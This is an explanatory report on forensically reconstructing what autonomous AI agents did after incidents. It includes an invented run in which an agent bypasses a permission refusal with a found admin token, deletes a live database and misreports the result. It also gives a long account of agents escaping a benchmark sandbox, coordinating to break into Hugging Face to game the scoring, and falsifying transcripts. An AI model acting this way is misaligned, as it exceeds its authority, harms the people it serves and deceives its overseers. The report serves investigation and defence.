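# Reconstructing what an autonomous AI agent did, and why, after an incident

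## What is being reconstructed, and why is it hard?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again, often for hours and without a person approving each step. When a run causes harm, somebody has to work out what the agent did, which actions caused the harm, where the run went wrong and what the agent was trying to do. This work draws on digital forensics (the recovery and interpretation of evidence from computers) and on accident investigation in fields such as aviation. The discipline is young. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, present what is to their knowledge the first forensic analysis of a personal AI assistant, an open-source program called OpenClaw.

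Real incidents have outpaced the published research. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 its models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked real systems during security tests. In both cases, people used stored records to work out what the agents had done.

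### The agent loop

The contents of those records depend on how the agent works. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, meaning the software around the model, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may use, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns text, which often opens with reasoning (its chain of thought) and ends in either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, open a page or edit a file. If there is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool call. In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, Claude runs a failing set of tests,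 reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that they pass.

The model only produces text. If it outputs a request to delete a file, the file remains until the harness carries out the request. The harness usually also records the run, but its record covers only what passed through it. A command's effects on another machine are missing from that record unless they appeared in the command's output.

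The model also retains no memory of the run between queries. It has only the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, and long runs exceed that limit. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the accumulated input with a shorter list of items that represents it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost during compaction. A subagent, an agent that another agent starts for part of its task, begins a new conversation without the parent's earlier turns, and the parent receives only its final response. So an instruction at the top of a stored record may have been missing from the model's context window nine hundred steps later, and a subagent may never have received it.

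### An invented run

Suppose a small online shop asks an agent to free up disk space on its test server and tells it not to touch anything customers use. The run goes like this.

1. The agent lists the databases on the test server. The largest has the name "orders_copy".
2. It starts a subagent to find out whether any program still uses that database. The subagent searches the test server's files, finds no mention of it, and returns one line: nothing uses it.
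3. The conversation has grown long, and the harness compacts it. The summary keeps the goal of freeing space and drops the warning about customers.
4. The agent sends a command to delete "orders_copy". The server refuses, because the agent's account has no right to delete databases.
5. The agent searches the disk for another way in and finds an administrator's access token in an old script.
6. It runs the command again with the token and the script's settings. Those settings point to the live server, where a database of the same name has held the shop's current orders since a hurried migration in the spring. The server deletes it. The harness records a success, and the agent reports that it has removed an unused test copy.

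In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the entire production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, in a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

The trajectory of a run is the sequence of actions the agent took, with their effects. The transcript is the stored record of the run's messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. In the shop's case, the loss of the live database is part of the trajectory but isn't recorded in the transcript. A reader who relied on the transcript alone would conclude that the agent had deleted a test copy, even though nobody has tampered with the file. The subagent's search leaves a different kind of gap. The search was too narrow, but the parent's transcript contains only the one-line answer.

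Transcripts can also be wrong about the agent's own actions. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes comparing the tool calls an agent reports with data that a separate program intercepts as the calls run. It sorts the mismatches into four types: fabricated calls, omitted calls, calls reported under a different tool name, and calls reported with different inputs. This check works only if someone installed the separate program before the run. Otherwise, the investigator has to look for traces on the machines the agent touched.

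### Four questions

Gruber and Hilgert distinguish between two activities. The first produces a timeline of what the agent did, without trying to explain it. The second, attribution, uses only the evidence already recovered and reasons about how it is related. An inquiry has to do both, and the shop's owners would want answers to four questions that require quite different material.

*What did the agent do?* The transcript records the delete command and its time. The live server's log records the name of the deleted database, the machine the server runs on and the account that issued the command. That log is needed to establish that the shop lost its current orders and not a test copy. The model's reasoning doesn't help, because it repeats the mistake of treating the live database as a test copy.

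The basic causal question, which *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) credits to Schneider and Breitinger, is whether an AI system caused a specific event and, if it did, what triggered the action. The order of events is not enough to answer it. A nightly clean-up job that used the same administrator's token could have deleted the database in the same minute. To rule that out, the investigator needs evidence that ties the deletion to the agent's process, such as a record of the network connection from the test server. The systems around the agent can also be among the causes. PocketOS founder Jer Crane put more weight on those systems than on the model's decision, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports: one call could wipe a storage volume without confirmation, the backups were on that same volume, and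 access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach from one environment into another.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts such causes into system factors (training, standing instructions, the code around the model), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information available) and cognitive errors (failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts). In the shop's run, the compaction that dropped the warning is a system factor, the misleading database name is a contextual factor, and treating one line from a subagent as proof is a cognitive error. An investigator would look for evidence of the first in the harness's code and settings, the second in the history of the migration, and the third in the transcript. The framework is good for identifying possible causes, but it does not measure how much each contributed, and in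 this run all of them may have been necessary.

*Which decision mattered?* The agent could have asked the subagent where it had looked, stopped when the server refused, or checked which server the script's settings pointed to. Any of these might have saved the database, but no log can show which would have, because a log records only the run that took place. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests such alternatives by experiment. A reviewer names one step and a replacement action. The experimenters then reset the environment to its exact state just before that step, execute the replacement and let the agent continue alone. They repeat this several times and score the replacement by the fraction of replays in which the agent completes its task correctly. In the shop's case, investigators could replay the run from the refusal at step 4 and count how often the agent looks for another credential. If it does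 so in nine replays out of ten, the refusal was a weak barrier, and the fault lies more in a general tendency of the model than in one unlucky choice. If it does so in only one, step 5 looks like the point where the run went wrong. These replays require access to the same model and a convincing copy of both servers.

*What was the agent trying to do?* At step 5, the agent may have believed it was allowed to use the token. It may have recognised the refusal as a limit and bypassed it to finish the job. Or it may have treated the refusal only as a technical fault, like a full disk. All three explanations produce identical commands and server logs. To distinguish them, an investigator needs the chain of thought at steps 4 to 6, the text that remained in the context window after compaction, and probably replays with the warning about customers restored. The Decoder reports that METR, a non-profit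 that evaluates AI models, wants inquiries to centre on the "motives" behind an agent's misbehaviour.

Asking an agent why it acted may not reveal the real reason. When asked, the PocketOS agent produced the confession that Live Science used for its headline. The model writes such a confession after the event, and it may be only a plausible account put together from the transcript. Even reasoning from the time of the action needs to be interpreted with care. Anthropic first explained the Claude attacks by what the models believed about their surroundings, but later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

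### Monitoring and debugging

Live monitoring uses much of the same material as an investigation, but it examines a run while it is still going on. A monitor might have blocked step 6, but it would have had to decide in seconds, from the steps up to that point, whether an administrator's token in an agent's command was normal for this shop. An investigator knows the outcome, has weeks, and can collect logs from other companies, but can no longer prevent the incident. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating systems of several agents, distinguishes both activities from forensic readiness, which means arranging in advance for the evidence to exist.

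A developer who is debugging wants to fix the fault, can usually trigger it again on a machine they control, and can work from any run that shows it. An inquiry has to account for one particular past run, possibly to a court or to a company that disputes the account, so it matters whether the log is genuine as well as whether the explanation is plausible. The exact reset in *ReplayRCA* depends on laboratory conditions. The shop's customers have since placed more orders and the outside services have changed their answers, so the live server will never return to its state before step 6.

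### The difficulties

Reconstruction is hard partly because the records are long. The Claude runs that Anthropic investigated each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. One contained 1,881 actions and two compactions; the model settled on its harmful plan at around action 70 and carried it out at around action 1,400. For the Hugging Face intrusion, Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's count of about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days. Fortune (2026) notes that most of these actions failed, so the steps an investigator needs are scattered among thousands that led nowhere. Finding the right runs can also be a large job. Anthropic's first search missed one incident, and the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

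Volume matters more because rerunning the agent does not give the same result. Gruber and Hilgert trace the variation to three sources: the model samples its output partly at random, the harness assembles a slightly different context each time, and outside services return different answers. In their tests, the same request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes changed a line in a file of standing tasks, so the absence of an expected trace is weak evidence that the request was never made.

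They also found that OpenClaw does not store the context window as the model received it, so an investigator must reconstruct it from memory and configuration files that may have changed since. The model's reasoning is often unavailable too. Bolin shows that Codex receives a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt, so a customer with a complete copy of the local files can read only the summary.

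An investigator also has to establish whose action it was. The shop's server log would show the administrator's name beside the deletion at step 6, because the agent used the administrator's token. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* lists "under whose authority?" among the questions a record should answer, but according to *HANSARD*, no identity standard now in production traces an authorization back to the person who originally gave it. Where people and agents share credentials, the investigator has to tell their actions apart by timing, machine or style of work.

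The last difficulty is that an agent with broad access may be able to alter the records of its own run. Until recently this was mostly a theoretical worry. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and that roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were false in places. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but it still changes how an investigator reads a transcript, because a false entry looks like any other until someone compares it with a record the agent could not alter.

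## How was the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion reconstructed?

Three groups reconstructed the intrusion, each from different records. Hugging Face, the victim, had the logs of its own systems and some files the attacker had left on an outside machine. OpenAI, which ran the agents, had their transcripts, its own security alerts and a shared store where the agents left each other messages. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying how the agents had reasoned and worked together.

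### The event in outline

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. The agents ran in isolated environments with no direct internet access and with some of OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. They could install software through Artifactory, a package store OpenAI hosted internally. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

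Artifactory could reach the internet, and from 8 July the agents used flaws in it to send out their own requests. On 9 July they took over a machine that a customer of the cloud company Modal had rented, and used it as their base. The next day an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet. On 11 July agents exploited the way Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets to run commands on its servers. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

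### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face published its first account, the *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. By then it had a log of more than 17,000 events, which its staff had sorted with AI agents in hours instead of days. The company could say how the attacker had got in, which kinds of credentials it had taken and that it had spread over a weekend. It had concluded that the attacker was an autonomous agent system, but did not know which model the system used. It was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customer data.

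A much fuller timeline followed on 27 July. According to the company's summary, quoted by Schneier on Security, the agents had kept logs on the Modal machine, and Hugging Face's staff copied some of them while stopping the intrusion. They translated the entries into commands and matched them with the company's own records from its servers and programming interface, which showed how the servers responded to what the agents tried. Much of the agents' material was encrypted and split into pieces, and the analysts used an AI model to decipher most of it.

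The roughly 17,600 recovered actions form about 6,280 clusters and run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts of 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130, so about 44% of the recovered activity fell on 11 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from only part of the logs on one staging machine, so the real total was probably higher.

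The timeline also largely established what customer data the agents had reached. The only customer content they had accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar benchmark. They had also read some operational records of search queries.

Hugging Face had much less evidence of its own about what happened before the agents reached the Modal machine. Its summary refers readers to OpenAI's account for the escape from OpenAI's test environment, and presents the motive, stealing the test solutions, as something the company inferred. The summary also uses the singular "the agent" throughout.

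### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI had the transcripts, with the models' full reasoning, and the contents of Artifactory, including the storage its responders had preserved when they took a compromised copy offline on 5 July. It also had files from an account on an outside storage service, where the agents had stored data and tools. From these it built a table of events timed to the minute, starting with the first file that an agent is known to have written to Artifactory, on 20 April. OpenAI counted 41 Hugging Face server processes on which agents had run code, and four private code repositories that they had downloaded.

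As the operator, OpenAI could also compare the agents' behaviour with the tasks it had given them. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Nobody could have found this pattern from Hugging Face's logs. OpenAI concluded that apparently impossible tasks were a significant reason why agents looked for other ways to succeed. It also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. The two findings are hard to separate, since an agent stuck on a hopeless task also runs for longer and has more time to find the board.

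OpenAI held this evidence for weeks but did not realise until 20 July that its agents had attacked anyone outside the company.

### What the behavioural inquiry added

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked mainly from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They tried to trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them. A message often made little sense alone, but the transcript around it showed what the writer wanted and what the reader did next.

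The transcripts had rough start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators therefore looked for points where the real time appeared in a transcript, for instance because an agent had run a command that prints the date. They estimated the times in between by spacing the steps evenly, and checked the method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

The investigators also had to find out how many relevant transcripts they were missing. On their first two visits they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages from the board at random and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but they could find the writer of only three of those 15 in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then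 supplied a broader set, chosen by searching for any transcript that mentioned the board. With that set, the investigators repeated the test on a new sample of 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them.

The larger set changed their understanding. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared repeatedly on the board, was a stage in a joint project, but it was the name of an agent that was one of the main organisers. They discovered the falsified transcript entries only on the last visit. A selection based on known signs of an intrusion tends to return behaviour that investigators already know to look for, so it is worth testing against a random sample.

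The inquiry also had limits. Almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, and the inquiry did not cover the agents' later attack on OpenAI's systems. The investigators relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details of what happened inside Hugging Face. They also left most of the reading to AI systems that made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while.

### What the records showed together

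The investigators learned the scale of the operation by matching the board with the transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The copy of the board contained about 1.2 million entries because agents cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them. Reassembled, the entries came to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The figure of 700 agents comes from an AI classifier that went through every transcript. It includes agents that only did clearly preparatory work, such as searching the internet for exposed credentials, as well as those that attacked Hugging Face's systems, so it is not a count of agents that got inside the servers. Still, the intruder was a loose group of hundreds of agents that shared passwords, handed out assignments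 and sometimes got in each other's way, although the victim's summary describes it as one agent.

The transcripts also help explain why Hugging Face's daily counts fell by half from 11 to 12 July, a day before the company shut the agents out. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' AI analysis had classed as the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators think some outside process killed them, but they do not know what it was. From the logs alone, the drop could suggest that the attacker had found what it wanted.

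The sources also give different times for the start of the board. OpenAI dates the first entry on the rebuilt Artifactory to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date the first message on the main board to about 23:00. Both are probably right, because the agent that founded the board first noticed that it could create folders in Artifactory and made several as a test. Seven hours later, when it was stuck on its task, it thought of putting a request for help in a folder's name. A server log records a test folder and a message as the same kind of event, so investigators need the agent's reasoning to tell them apart.

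Hugging Face and OpenAI were best placed to reconstruct the incident, but one difference between their accounts remains unresolved. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, gives 04:01 UTC on 9 July as the time of the first administrator-level command that Hugging Face recovered from an outside sandbox. The first such access that OpenAI confirmed on the Modal machine was at 11:34. If both times refer to the same machine, the gap of more than seven hours may only reflect what each company was able to confirm.

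### Signals that nobody joined up

The message board was two months old by the time of the attack. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file that was missing from its task. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board.

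OpenAI had several chances to notice, as its technical report and its later summary set out.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. | The leaders of the July response did not know what the board was or why it mattered. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, an automated check of which services on a network accept connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. |
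| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed under the agents' traffic. Responders found signs that someone had gained administrator control of it. | They took it offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken in. | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
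| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. | They contacted Hugging Face about replacing them. |

People inside OpenAI had therefore seen the message board twice before the outage, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response in early July were not aware of the board or of the significance of the agents' communication. The leaders treated the event as a break-in through a software flaw, fixed the flaw and reported it to the vendor. The rebuild wiped the live message board as a side effect.

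That did not change the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the board and the route to the internet existed. When testing resumed, agents reached the internet again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and that afternoon they found a new way to leave messages.

OpenAI's explanation is partly that behaviour of this kind does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. The individual signals support this, since a note asking for a missing file looks like an oddity of training, a crashed package store like a reliability problem, and a port sweep like a security matter. The sweep may also have seemed harmless because it came from a test in which agents were supposed to attack things, though OpenAI does not say why its on-call staff let the run continue.

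OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they were not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents often stated plainly in their reasoning what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitors' detection of exactly these behaviours after the incident, so the comparison makes them look more effective than they are. An alert also might not have stopped the agents, since people investigated one on 27 June, found the message board and let the run continue.

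OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But in its shorter summary of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have".

The discovery of 20 July was almost accidental. The responders thought they were working on an internal incident, and contacted Hugging Face because they had found its credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own break-in, which suggested that both companies might be investigating the same event. Two further matches made this much more likely: Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. For at least four days, the two companies had held pieces of the same evidence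 without knowing it. A general description of "an autonomous agent" could not have connected the two inquiries as the matching credentials did.

### How the public account changed

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and said that all the evidence suggested they were intent on finding a solution to the test. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had yet given the exact date of the attack. Hugging Face published a timeline with the dates three days later. Dubach notes that the company later clarified this timeline. The whole recovered campaign lasted four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's own systems for only about two and a half.

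On 28 July, OpenAI changed its description of the main model from "pre-release" to an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. In the same update, the company disclosed that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident.

Until August, public accounts began in July and made the intrusion look like a sudden escape during one test. That month OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference, which Willison (2026) used to compile a chronology starting in early May. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* includes the first notes in Artifactory, the outage and the exchange over the credentials. The technical report added the port-sweep alert of 27 June and the decision to let that run continue.

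The largest revision concerned the agents' motive. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mostly to look for records of other test runs, which they hoped would show how the scoring worked and so how to fool it. Hugging Face and OpenAI had both said in July that the agents wanted the test solutions. But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any ExploitGym task, so most had little need to steal an answer. They were concerned with the scoring because they believed, from reading the benchmark's published paper, that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag.

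OpenAI's summary of 26 August largely agrees. It says that in many cases agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag. However, OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Each description may be true of different agents, since there were hundreds and they did not all reason alike. In any case, the agents were wrong about the scoring, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. They could have submitted the one they had.

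## Which methods carry over from conventional digital forensics?

The procedures for securing evidence and the practice of testing rival explanations against it carry over almost unchanged. But many older techniques assume that the same program given the same input will leave the same traces, and that assumption does not carry over.

### Securing the evidence

The *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an investigation into four phases. During collection, analysts identify possible sources of data, copy them and protect the copies. During examination, they extract the relevant data, which may be five of the millions of entries in one day's firewall log. During analysis, they use this data to answer the questions that prompted the investigation, or establish that no answer is possible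 yet. During reporting, they write up their findings and should discuss every explanation that remains plausible.

Analysts decide what to collect first by weighing each source's likely value, the effort of getting it, and its volatility, meaning how soon it will disappear. In *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, Brezinski and Killalea (2002) rank the sources on a typical computer from most to least volatile: the contents of the processor, memory and the list of running programs, temporary files, the disk, logs on other machines, and archives. They advise investigators to collect before they analyse, and to leave the machine on until they have finished collecting.

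With an agent, the most volatile evidence is often the text in the model's context window, which the harness may hold only in memory. The virtual machine the agent worked in may not last much longer. As Breitinger, Studiawan and Hargreaves note in *SoK* (2025), a "systematization of knowledge" about event reconstruction, cloud users can easily delete such machines along with their logs. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw deletes log files more than 24 hours old when its logger starts, so restarting the program to diagnose a problem may also destroy the log that recorded it.

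The advice to leave the machine on is hard to follow while an agent is still deleting things. *An Event-Based Digital Forensic Investigation Framework* (Carrier and Spafford, 2004) describes a common response to break-ins, in which investigators keep the system running but kill suspect processes, filter the network traffic and copy the important logs. But killing an agent's process could destroy its context window. Suspending the whole virtual machine stops the agent and preserves its memory, although subagents on other machines will keep running, as will any jobs the agent has already scheduled there.

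Investigators then have to show that nobody changed the evidence after they collected it. They compute a digest of the original and another of the copy, and check that the two match. A digest is a short value that in practice changes if any part of the data changes. From then on they work only on the copy. They also keep a chain of custody, a log of who found the evidence, who has held or examined it, when, and how they stored it. ISO/IEC's 2012 international standard, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition and preservation of digital evidence*, covers this handling and is meant to help organisations exchange evidence across jurisdictions. The contents list of its 2016 European edition includes an annex on the minimum documentation for transferring evidence. The British standards body BSI lists the standard as current but under review.

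For agents, the custody record should also describe the search that produced the evidence. The first transcripts that OpenAI gave the outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion were presumably faithful copies, but they covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. Brezinski and Killalea want evidence to be complete as well as authentic, and comparing digests can't reveal files that a search missed.

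Chain of custody also protects a file only after someone collects it. If an agent falsified its transcript during the run, investigators can copy the false version exactly and every later integrity check will pass. Detecting the change requires safeguards that are in place when the transcript is written, such as hash chains or a second record that the agent could not reach.

### From traces to events

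*Defining Event Reconstruction of Digital Crime Scenes* (Carrier and Spafford, 2004) treats reconstruction as hypothesis testing and sets out a procedure for it. It defines an event as anything that changes an object, such as a file or a running process. An object is a cause of an event if the event used its characteristics, and an effect if the event changed it.

The investigator picks an important effect and searches backwards for anything that could have caused it, noting what else each candidate would have needed. The investigator then takes one candidate and searches forward for other effects it should have left. After testing that candidate, the investigator sets it aside, returns to the original effect and looks for a different event that could have produced it, to avoid accepting the first explanation that fits.

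For the invented shop, the effect is the missing database on the live server. The backward search finds two possible causes, the agent's command and the nightly clean-up job, both of which used the same administrator's token. The forward search can distinguish between them. If the agent deleted the database, the test server should have a record of an outgoing connection, and the live server should have recorded the test server's address. If the clean-up job deleted it, the job's log should show a run at that time.

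Proving that the agent sent the command would not rule out the job, which could have deleted the database a second earlier. But the harness recorded that the command succeeded. If this server returns an error for an attempt to delete a database that no longer exists, that record is strong evidence that the job did not delete the database first. An investigator can test this on a spare copy of the server in a few minutes.

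Sometimes the evidence that would prove what caused an event is gone. Carrier and Spafford give the example of a burglar who drills through a wall, changes the drill bit and leaves the drill behind. The drill made the hole, but it no longer has the bit that would prove it. An agent that writes a short script, runs it and deletes it leaves a similar gap. The investigator can still propose that the script existed. Carrier and Spafford attach a confidence value to each reconstructed event, and that value should reflect how much of the explanation rests on missing evidence.

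### Merging timelines

Most reconstructions need a single timeline that combines records from several machines. Breitinger and colleagues describe each entry as a time, a source and a context, where the context is what the time refers to, such as the "modified" field of a particular file. Software extracts the times, converts them to one format and time zone, and sorts them. The result is a list of entries, from which investigators still have to infer the events. In the shop's timeline, the entry "success" shows only that a server accepted a command, and an investigator who inferred from it that the agent removed an unused test copy would be wrong.

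Sorting by time works only if the clocks agree. Suppose the live server's clock is 90 seconds slow and nobody has noticed. The merged timeline looks like this:

| Recorded time | Machine | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:41 | Live server | Administrator's token accepted |
| 14:00:42 | Live server | Database "orders_copy" deleted |
| 14:01:02 | Test server | Agent's first delete command refused |
| 14:01:40 | Test server | Agent reads the old script with the token |
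| 14:02:10 | Test server | Agent sends the second delete command |

Adding 90 seconds to the live server's entries puts the deletion at 14:02:12, two seconds after the command. Without that correction, the database seems to have disappeared before the agent found the token, which would clear the agent and point to the clean-up job. The order of entries within each machine is correct either way, because a fixed offset shifts them all by the same amount.

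In another *SoK*, on intrusion detection, Heinzl and Nissl (2026) give a rule for when recorded times show which of two events came first. If one clock may be wrong by up to δ₁ and the other by up to δ₂, the recorded order is certain only when the two times differ by more than δ₁ + δ₂. Suppose the investigator knows that the test server's clock is right to within a second, and the live server's only to within 90 seconds. The sum is 91 seconds, but the recorded times of the deletion and the second command are only 88 seconds apart, so the uncorrected timeline cannot show which came first. Once the investigator has measured the offset to within half a second, the sum falls to 1.5 seconds. The corrected gap is two seconds, so the order is then certain.

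Errors of this size occur. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74% had clocks within ten seconds of a reference clock. Time zone mistakes cause larger errors, usually of whole hours.

Brezinski and Killalea tell investigators to record the difference between each machine's clock and universal time when they collect the evidence. Clocks drift, so the difference may not have been the same on the day of the incident. Investigators can check this by finding an event whose true time is known from an independent source. The Hugging Face investigators did this when they dated transcripts from the output of commands that print the time. In the shop's case, investigators could align the two servers' clocks using a routine backup that both servers recorded. Using the disputed deletion would not work, because it would mean assuming that the agent's command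 caused the deletion, and the timeline would then appear to confirm that assumption.

Investigators can order some events without timestamps, because one event depends on the other. A server cannot accept a connection before a client opens it, and a process cannot act before another process starts it. Provenance graphs record these dependencies. They also help when it is unclear what a timestamp marks. A harness might timestamp a tool call when the model requests it or when the result comes back, and for a slow command these could be many minutes apart.

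None of this protects against a careful forgery, because invented times can be consistent with each other. Intrusion research has mostly not addressed this problem. Heinzl and Nissl audited 38 papers on detection systems and found that 28 either trusted the captured or stored evidence or put its manipulation out of scope. None of the 38 specified which conclusions would still hold if records were deleted, delayed or forged. An investigator of an agent therefore has to establish early which logs the agent's account could write to, and base the important conclusions on the others.

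### What changes with agents

Carrier and Spafford thought ordering events could be easier on a computer than at a physical crime scene, because "computers are deterministic". If several programs could have written a file, an investigator can run each in an isolated copy of the system and see which leaves the same traces. If a conventional program does not reproduce those traces under the original conditions, that is strong evidence that it did not write the file.

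An agent may leave different traces each time it handles the same request. Gruber and Hilgert took disk images before and after each action in OpenClaw and compared them, which is a standard way to learn what traces a program leaves. Configuration files, credential stores, folder layout and file creation patterns stayed the same from run to run, but the reasoning text, the sequence of tools and the notes the agent wrote for itself varied. Examiners can therefore still use this method to learn where to look and how to interpret what they find, but they can't use it to be certain that a given request produced a given trace.

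An agent may handle the same request in different ways, so the examiner has to reason with probabilities when a trace is missing. Suppose repeated tests show that an agent asked for a reminder creates a scheduled job 70% of the time and edits its list of standing tasks the other 30%. The chance of finding no scheduled job is then 0.3 if the user asked for a reminder and close to 1 if the user did not, so a missing job favours "no request" by a factor of about 3.3. If the agent were a program that always created the job, its absence would practically settle the matter. Finding neither trace would be much stronger evidence than finding no job, so the examiner needs to know every trace an action can leave, including the less common ones.

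A second technique is to examine an executable file and list what it could do, such as open certain files or connect on a certain port. This is much less useful for an agent, because nobody can tell from an agent's code how it will behave. Analysing the harness does show which tools the model had and what each could do, which gives the outer limits of the agent's behaviour. But if one of the tools runs arbitrary commands, those limits are roughly whatever the agent's account had permission to do, and the model determined what the agent did within them. For the shop, reading the code could establish that the agent was able to search the disk for credentials, but not that it was likely to.

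A conventional investigator can copy the suspect program along with the disk, but usually can't copy an AI agent's model. Commercial models generally run on their providers' servers, and a provider may withdraw the version involved before the inquiry ends. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw's files record the provider and model version for each session, including changes partway through, so an examiner can at least tell which version to request. Asking the provider to preserve that version and its settings should be one of the first steps, alongside copying the disk. Brezinski and Killalea expect investigators to be ready to repeat their methods exactly and to let independent experts test them. Without the model, the other side's expert can check the calculations from earlier replays but cannot run new ones. In the Hugging Face case, most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model,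 so outside experts would have needed OpenAI's help from the start.

Unlike older software, agents also leave text that purports to explain each action. Gruber and Hilgert regard this reasoning as the closest available approximation to an agent's intent. They found the summaries from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, insightful and comprehensive, but they warn that this reasoning often omits what actually shaped a model's answers. It is probably most useful as a source of hypotheses. If the shop's agent wrote that it was switching to the administrator's token because the first command had failed, the investigator can look for the refusal in the server's log. The log can confirm that the command failed, but the claim that the agent switched tokens for that reason needs separate evidence.

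An examiner who follows only the conventional checklist may never look at the agent's reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert discuss an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's software for running several agents together, in which Walker and colleagues examined disks, memory and network traffic. The study did not consider reasoning or structured records of actions as categories of evidence. AutoGen's developers had also dropped its runtime logging by then, so the study recovered neither reasoning nor action records.

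### What courts ask of an expert's method

Carrier and Spafford reserve the word "forensic" for investigations whose results a court can use. The requirements differ from court to court. They give the example of the Daubert guidelines, which some US courts use to judge whether scientific and technical evidence is reliable. The court considers whether the expert's procedure has been published and tested, whether it has an error rate, and whether the field generally accepts it.

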